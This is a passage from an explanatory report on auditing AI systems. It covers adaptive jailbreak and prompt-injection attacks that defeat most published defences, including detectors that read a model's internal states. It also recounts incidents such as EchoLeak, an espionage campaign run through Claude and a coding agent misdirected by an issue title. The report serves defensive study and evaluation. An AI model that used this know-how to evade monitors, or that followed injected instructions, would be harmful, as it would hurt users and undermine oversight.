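| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model, and more calls to the tools did not help.

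The tools changed the predictors' answers, but often for the worse. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a streamer the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from an example setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations as being about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the example would make no difference. Without the tool, the predictor had noticed that the name came from the example.

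Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Of 479 claims in which part of the prompt really did cause the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included that causal link for only 3. A planted behaviour can be easier to spot, because it may appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as submarines in a discussion of gardening. The cause of a natural behaviour is often something already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

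This test is not directly comparable with AuditBench, where the investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour. Here the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. The tools might be equally poor at identifying the causes of planted behaviours. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a fairly clear cause that an edit could test. An auditor who can query the model should run the edit, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for feature attributions. Tools that read activations would be more valuable where no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. But the tools did not help on questions that researchers could check, so the results give little reason to trust them in those cases.

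The natural-language autoencoder might also suggest causes that an auditor would not otherwise think of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which it had apparently done this. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models from before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause that the tool had found was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. This suggests that an auditor should ask a language model for likely causes and test those before turning to the activations, although four cases are too few to show that the tool never contributes a new idea.

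## Attacks redesigned against each defence

A real attacker can study a defence and change an attack that fails, whereas a planted flaw stays the same while an auditor looks for it. Many robustness audits leave out this adaptation. They replay a static attack and report how often it works.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may be poor evidence that a defence works. Suppose a company trains a filter on a public collection of 1,000 prompt injections, and the filter then blocks 990 of them. The audit reports an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker can start from the ten that got through and write more like them.

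The stored attacks may also be too weak for the model, with or without a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that a standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no defence installed. An automated search for better wording succeeded in 75% of cases. An auditor who added a useless defence to this model and ran the standard injection would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence.

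### How an attack adapts

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Score each one by running it on the defended system and rating how close it comes to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method of writing candidates, using what worked and what failed, and start again.

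The attacks came from four families, all of which score each attempt and use the results to improve the next. Gradient-based attacks need white-box access and calculate which changes of wording would help. They are unreliable on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. In reinforcement learning attacks, an attacking model writes the attempts, and training adjusts its weights to favour the kinds that score well. Search attacks keep a pool of earlier attempts and have a language model rewrite the best of them. In the fourth family, people write and revise the attempts by hand.

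The score largely determines whether the loop makes progress. If the attacker learns only that every candidate failed, it can't tell which came closest and must search almost at random. In the search attack, a second language model therefore read the system's responses and rated each attempt from 1 to 10. A badly chosen score can also mislead the evaluator. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a target word many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

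### What happened to defences for image classifiers

Some years earlier, defences for image classifiers had also failed against attacks redesigned to defeat them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making the network's gradients useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no gradient. This stopped the usual attacks, which follow the gradient, but the damaging alterations still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly by substituting an approximate gradient.

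Later developers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences that developers had already tested this way.

Computing new attacks against the network throughout its training and teaching it the right answers was the one approach that survived. Nasr and colleagues note that the resulting robustness covers only the kinds of alteration used in training. This robustness is also far from complete. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported that their best classifier was right on about 74% of CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker could alter each pixel by up to eight steps of brightness. It would have misclassified some of the rest even without an attack.

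### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the attacks that they thought most likely to work. These are the main results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
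| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised instruction against harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
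| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from repeating a secret word | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

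The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about as high as it was without the defence. The original papers on most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero.

The filters failed because many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, often presented as a routine step required before the user's task. A filter that blocked all such text would also block much genuine email. The filters were already too strict for most uses. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard.

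With the two prompting defences against injection, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks redesigned for each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure makes the defences look more effective against static attacks than they usually were. It comes from using Spotlighting on the MetaSecAlign model, where the static attack worked only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

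The results cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed the original test for each defence where they could, so the tasks and goals differ. They also assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. When the search attack succeeded, however, it often needed few queries. The median number before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. A provider that blocked users after a few failed attempts might stop some of these searches, but an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

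The underlying model made a large difference. The next table gives the success rates of the search attack on a set of 80 agent tasks:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't quite support this, since Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would normally produce with 80 tasks. They expect a larger attack budget would break this model too, which is plausible but still a prediction.

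### Five hundred people against the same defences

The human attackers were over 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which defences, if any, protected a given model. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each combination and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

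Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. Such a defence is worth having against casual attackers but offers much less protection against a determined one. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

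Real attempts are not independent, so treating them as independent can exaggerate the risk. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for adaptive injections against its Claude Opus 4.5 model in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. An audit that reported only the 4.7% would badly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, so auditors should report success rates at several numbers of attempts.

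### Pop-ups that misdirect web agents

Agents that use websites face injections in images as well as text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defences could stop agents from obeying a deceptive pop-up, such as a request to sign in again. The visible text looked harmless, and the address behind the button did not appear in the screenshot. An attack counted as successful if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

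The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights. A language model revised the pop-up's wording and appearance for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. Zhang and colleagues report average success rates of 91.87% against ten defences for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% against eleven defences for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

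Those averages owe less to adaptation than the benchmark's title suggests. The same pop-ups, without any adaptation, already succeeded about 78% and 81% of the time on average, because most of the defences hardly reduced the attack at all. Adaptation mattered for three of them:

| Defence | Agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
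| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| ICD | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| ICD | Screenshots and page elements | 90.9% | 95.2% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pop-ups partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders around the page often triggered that check on their own. DeAction's alarms had a better basis, because it compares each proposed action with the user's task, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with one type of agent.

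Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their fixed attack pages. The attack's success rate on those pages fell to 0%, but the detector now flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, compared with 1.1% before. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The agents in the main tests ran on a small open model with 8 billion weights. The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, but larger commercial agents may be harder to fool.

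### Restricting what an agent may do

All the defences described so far try to recognise a malicious instruction or train the model to ignore it. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and limits the damage. Narisetty and colleagues compare this approach with the history of SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by setting the structure of the database query before adding the user's text, rather than by filtering out suspicious text.

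CaMeL, a 2025 design, does something similar for agents. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program of the steps to take. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot choose steps. If a user asks for a summary of a recipe page, the page can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends an email. CaMeL can also track where each piece of data came from and check it against a policy before any sensitive action. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen tasks.

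*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that could see only whether an injection had worked. A language model revised each injection for only six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, this raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard on a different model, but their attacker could also see the filter's confidence scores and had up to 800 queries.

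Designs that restrict actions resisted adaptive attacks better. Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions, kept their success rate to 7.7%, compared with 52.4% without a defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. ROPE, a 2026 design from members of the same research team, allows a sensitive action only if its details trace back to the user. It also kept success rates low, though an independent test would be more convincing.

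Narisetty and colleagues, from the company LaunchSafe, tested Progent separately on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is lower than the 4.2% for static attacks, which suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, and they acknowledge that a single hand-written attack cannot establish that the defence is sound. They add that these designs have not yet faced a standard independent test with strong white-box attacks.

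### What the restrictions cost and leave open

A design that blocks actions can also block the user's work. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT, another restrictive design, reduced it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL caused the largest reduction of any defence on four of the five models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off within CaMeL. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a company that uses CaMeL has the policy checks on.

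The restrictions work best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves little for an attacker to influence, while a request to do everything on a to-do list makes the agent's actions depend on what the list contains. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of tasks that left the action open. Restrictive designs kept the rate at or below 11% in both cases, partly by allowing the agent only to read, but an agent restricted in this way cannot complete most to-do lists. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, when a user asked CaMeL without policy checks to follow the instructions in a file, it wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, which removed the separation.

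Keeping untrusted data away from the planning model can also fail when several agents are connected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system in which the first agents correctly treat an injected instruction as untrusted data, but the model that plans the last agent's steps reads the instruction directly and follows it. Attackers can also inject false data instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues disguised false data as trusted details such as a sender's name. Their attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases against defences that kept the success rate of ordinary injections below 1%.

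Restricting a model's actions does nothing against most jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker and usually wants the text itself. Providers still have to rely on training and detection against these attacks. Even for injection, developers of training methods recommend using other protections as well. *SecOPD* (2026), for example, presents training designed to withstand adaptive injections, but advises deployers to keep filters, monitoring and limits on the tools an agent can use.

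### Explanations as alarms

A provider can also use explanations to detect attacks while a system is running. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, a feature attribution map usually highlights the dog. An altered photograph may get the label "dog" because of pixels scattered over the background. Without knowing the correct label, the provider could compute an attribution for every incoming image and raise an alarm if the attribution looked unlike those of normal images with the same label.

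The linear classifier already shows that this can fail without any effort from the attacker, because its gradient map is the same before and after the attack. With a deep network, the map usually changes, but an attacker who knows about the alarm can include the map in the attack. Instead of looking only for an alteration that produces the wrong answer, the attacker minimises

error on the attacker's chosen answer + λ × difference between the map and a normal-looking one,

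where λ sets how much the appearance of the map matters. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) used attacks of this kind against several explanation methods. The altered images received the wrong label while their explanations remained close to those of the original images. Dombrowski and colleagues had changed the map while keeping the answer; these attacks changed the answer while keeping the map.

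Something similar happens with detectors that read a language model's internal states or gradients instead of computing attributions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four such detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector. The attacker started from GCG, an automated method that adds an optimised string to a harmful request, and added a penalty for looking suspicious to the detector. The table gives the share of attack prompts that each detector caught:

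| Detector | Ordinary GCG | Adaptive, Llama 2 | Adaptive, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

MTK, their own detector, compares a prompt's distance from known harmless prompts with its distance from known harmful ones at each layer of the model. A harmless prompt tends to stay near other harmless prompts, while a jailbreak tends to move between the two groups from layer to layer. An attacker therefore has more to imitate than when a detector reads only one layer.

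The result is promising, but the attacker had to optimise an approximation of MTK, because MTK ranks a prompt's neighbours and a ranking has no usable gradient. Seven of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues examined had looked strong for a similar reason. A better approximation, or a search that needs no gradients, might do more damage. The developers also ran the test themselves, on two small models from 2023.

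### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that attackers have not learned to evade can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

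Only 95 of about 10,000 alerts are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, which can hide how many alerts would be false when attacks are rare. On Llama 2, MTK caught 76% of the adaptive attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, so about 94% of its alerts in a balanced test would be correct. At the same rates, a million requests that included 100 attacks would produce 76 real alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 660 would be real.

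If the provider refused every flagged request, it would turn away 9,999 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks. A second check on the flagged requests could reduce the false alarms. If it also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 190 alerts would remain, about 90 of them attacks. But two detectors often make related errors, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

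The provider also can't easily tell from the alerts that attackers have adapted. If the detection rate fell from 95% to 28%, the number of real alerts would drop by 67. But the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 100 from one batch of a million requests to the next, so the total would look normal. The provider would have to keep attacking its own detector to notice the change.

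## Attacks recorded against deployed systems

Nasr and colleagues broke nearly every defence they tested, but they had a large computing budget and targets that answered every query. Attackers outside the laboratory spend their own time and usually want money or information, so they may choose other methods. Incident records give some idea of their methods.

For each case, it helps to know what the attacker controlled, what harm followed and what revealed the attack. Attacks on real victims also need to be distinguished from demonstrations, in which a security researcher publishes a working attack that no criminal is known to have used.

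| Case | Attacker controlled | Recorded harm | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | A malicious file | None (demonstration) | Outside researchers |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | A web page | Unknown | The filter's own uncertainty, then human reviewers |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | None known (demonstration) | Outside researchers |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | Prompts | A small number of break-ins | The model's provider |
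| Cline, 2026 | The title of a bug report | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | An outside researcher found the weakness; who noticed the attack is unclear |

### An antivirus bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. In 2019 researchers at the Australian firm Skylight found that the network was strongly biased towards classing files associated with one video game as harmless. When they added text from the game to known malware, the product usually accepted it. CERT/CC's vulnerability note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) confirms that simple changes got most known malicious files past the product.

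The researchers' summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, gives a success rate of 100% for the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a sample of 384. SecurityWeek reported a rate of over 83% for 384 files. It also reported that the vendor had prepared an update while playing down the problem.

Skylight's researchers found the weakness by working out which features the network relied on, which is what an explanation method is supposed to show an auditor. The vendor could in principle have found it the same way, but a feature attribution for ordinary malware would not have pointed to the game, because the malware contained none of the game's text. The vendor would have had to examine the game's files and ask why they scored so well.

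### Whether attackers compute gradients

Pasting text into a file doesn't require computing a gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers typically use such simple methods, while researchers mostly study more elaborate ones. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, the usual research term for adversarial inputs. The database includes the Cylance bypass, but that was a demonstration.

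Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning filter looks for phishing sites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. In July 2022 the filter was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the filter's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that scammers have used for decades, and no evidence that the scammers had used gradients. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) mentions blurred logos and added background patterns among these tricks.

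This is good evidence that simple tricks still cause problems for a commercial filter, but weak evidence that nobody uses gradients. The reviewers saw only pages about which the filter was uncertain, so the sample would exclude any page that an attacker had optimised to make the filter confidently accept it. (Yuan and colleagues instead describe the 9,000 pages as false negatives, meaning phishing that the filter missed.) A finished page also doesn't reveal how its maker chose the changes. Even if reviewers could recognise every gradient-based page, finding none in a random sample of 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out gradient-based attacks, and they call for forensic methods that could identify them.

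Their account of why attackers might avoid gradients is more persuasive than the data. Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The earlier layers, some of which use no machine learning, block activity on a large scale, including the repeated queries that an adaptive attack needs. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also takes time to reach a decision, and spammers may never learn that a model made it. Nasr and colleagues' search attack would make little progress against such a system because it needs feedback after every attempt.

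Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on an attack algorithm. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place approach, although researchers who count only queries would rate it weaker.

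Later papers have repeated the claim more than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection, saying that attackers have no access to a deployed model's gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which reports an attack by researchers, allows that a real adversary might try random changes instead. But attackers can sometimes get around the lack of access by training a copy of the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a case in which a copy of an email filter from the security company Proofpoint could serve as a white-box target, and alterations that fooled the copy could then fool the original.

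Yuan and colleagues showed people 28 of the real pages that had evaded the commercial filter. People recognised these as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages, apparently because the tricks that helped them past the filter also made them less convincing. The participants knew that they were looking for phishing, so they were probably more alert than people reading their email. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues did not tell participants to look for phishing in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), but they included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison.

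Language models make attacks easier, because anyone who can write a sentence can attempt one and a chatbot normally gives the attacker immediate feedback.

### Emails that misdirect an assistant

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot retrieved that email, instructions inside it could make Copilot gather confidential data and send it out in a web request, without the employee clicking on anything.

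*EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past all of Copilot's protections, including a classifier for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links, and a list of approved web domains. The data left through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch addresses on Copilot's behalf. The classifier's failure is consistent with the laboratory results for filters. The route through Teams shows a weakness in designs that restrict actions, because a permitted service can pass data on to a destination that the list would have blocked.

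Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before the details became public in June 2025. The full title of *EchoLeak* calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was a controlled demonstration on a real product, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's potential severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

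*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the tool search the inbox and send what it found to the attacker's web address. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the user's browser and the employer's security logs might contain no sign of it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

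### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that had victims. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded.

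The attackers controlled only their prompts, so this was a jailbreak, not a prompt injection. They posed as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Real security testers make similar requests, so a robustness audit that counts refusals of obviously harmful prompts could easily miss this approach. The people harmed were not users of Claude and could not see the conversations.

Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and identified what it was after an investigation. It published its account on 13 November. A provider is well placed to detect this kind of misuse because it can see a user's requests together, even when each one looks harmless. But outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure without Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the incident is described because it sells an AI model and markets it as safe.

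### A bug report that led to a compromised release

A case from February 2026 involved both a prompt injection and real victims. In December 2025 the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, set up an AI agent to sort the bug reports posted on its public GitHub page. The agent had broad privileges, and anyone with a free account could write text for it to read. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) dates the weakness from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, the day he made it public. He had reported it privately and, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), had received no response.

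On 17 February somebody published an altered version of Cline's command-line program through the official channel. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated it also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a security blog's account of the attack. According to that account, the attacker put an instruction in an issue's title, and the agent that sorted issues followed it, which let the attacker obtain the credential needed to publish new versions.

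If those dates are right, the attacker probably stole the credential while the weakness was open and used it at least eight days later. Removing the vulnerable agent would not have been enough, because the stolen credential still worked. Khan's article may have given the attacker the idea, but the dates do not establish this. Khan says he tested the attack only on his own copy of the project.

The count of 4,000 machines is probably too precise, because the blog counted about 4,000 downloads, and one developer or automated build system can download a program several times. Some records in the AI Incident Database describe the case as a suspected "cache poisoning" attack. Cache poisoning means planting files in a store that a build system reuses, and is unrelated to poisoned training data.

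### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

An outsider's instructions led the Cline agent to do something its developers had not intended. An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked it, for example by deleting files in a folder when it was supposed only to sort them. The harm and the log of the agent's actions may look the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text could have helped in the Cline case but would not prevent the file deletion.

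An investigator can often tell whether an attack caused an agent's misbehavior by finding everything the agent read before it acted. If the agent stops misbehaving when the investigator removes one outsider's message and reruns the task several times, prompt injection is the likely cause. The espionage campaign also counts as an attack, since Claude was pursuing the goals of the people prompting it.

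### Injected instructions on the public web

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines how common the attempts are by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

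Researchers searched web pages for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, and found 27,860 matches. A match counted only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, which excluded tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of similar cases. They accepted any match in a page's HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. That left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) across 285 hosts.

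Most of these are not attacks by outsiders. Site owners had placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites, often to obstruct the programs that copy web pages for AI companies. Another 17.6% were in material such as job postings that contributors had supplied, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes:

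| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Instructions that try to steal information, like those in EchoLeak, were therefore very rare in this collection. They may be more common in email, which Common Crawl does not cover. The count is a lower limit for the web, because the search could miss instructions that were in other languages, disguised or inside images, and a site could show its instructions only to AI agents.

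When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 injected instructions, presented in four formats, the models obeyed in only 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test does not measure what an agent with access to email or payments might do.

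Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Khodayari and colleagues take this as a sign that injections last a long time. However, they only looked back at pages that still had an injection in October 2025. This leaves out injections that appeared and disappeared before then, so the typical lifetime may be much shorter.

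Google also scanned Common Crawl, and reports that most of its early matches were harmless text about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, Google filtered the matches with its Gemini model and human reviewers, and found pranks, search-engine tricks and some malicious attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cites Google's finding that malicious attempts grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't estimate how common injections are, so the increase could be 32% of a very small number. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which did a similar study, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

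### How the attacks came to light

Outside researchers found the flaws in Cylance, Copilot and Cline, human reviewers sorted the phishing pages, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign on its own service. None of the discoveries described here came from a feature attribution or a fairness audit. This is weak evidence about how useful those methods are, because companies may use explanation methods internally without saying so, and published accounts seldom list the tools that failed.

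The same pattern probably holds elsewhere. A demographic parity gap does not indicate whether an assistant will leak an email. An attribution might help an investigator identify which of the many texts an agent had read caused it to act, but only after someone suspects that particular action. The phishing filter came closest to detecting an attack by itself, using a simple measure of its own confidence rather than an explanation.

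Access logs help only the party that holds them. The provider's servers may record a ShadowLeak request that never appears in the victim's logs, and only Anthropic could see the spies' conversations with Claude. An outside auditor would have to ask the companies for these logs, which they have little reason to volunteer.

### Cases missing from the record

A company's report of no known exploitation is stronger evidence that no attacks occurred if the company was likely to notice them. If attackers had used a flaw 100 times and each attack had a 2% chance of being noticed, there would still be a 13% chance that nobody noticed any of them. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and could probably notice far more than 2% of attacks, but outsiders cannot estimate the figure.

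Changes in the number of reported cases are equally hard to interpret. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists one attacker label for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for its September 2026 misuse report. Misuse may have increased, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or it may have decided to publish more. The reports also differ in scope, since the earlier one covers a single campaign.

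Most records also omit how often attackers tried and failed. The espionage campaign is unusual in having a figure for targets, about 30, but that figure does not show how many requests Claude refused or how many other groups gave up. In the Cline case, one issue title worked, but nobody has published how many others failed. The web measurements count instructions but do not record whether any agent followed them. Nobody can calculate an attack success rate for a deployed product without counts of both attempts and successes, and usually only the product's provider has the logs needed to estimate them.

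## Audits of deployed systems and the laws that require them

Outsiders who can't obtain a company's logs must rely on what it publishes or on their own queries to its products, and the company can prepare for both. Some laws now require companies to commission audits or explain individual decisions, but leave many of the important choices to the companies.

### Searches that the company could see

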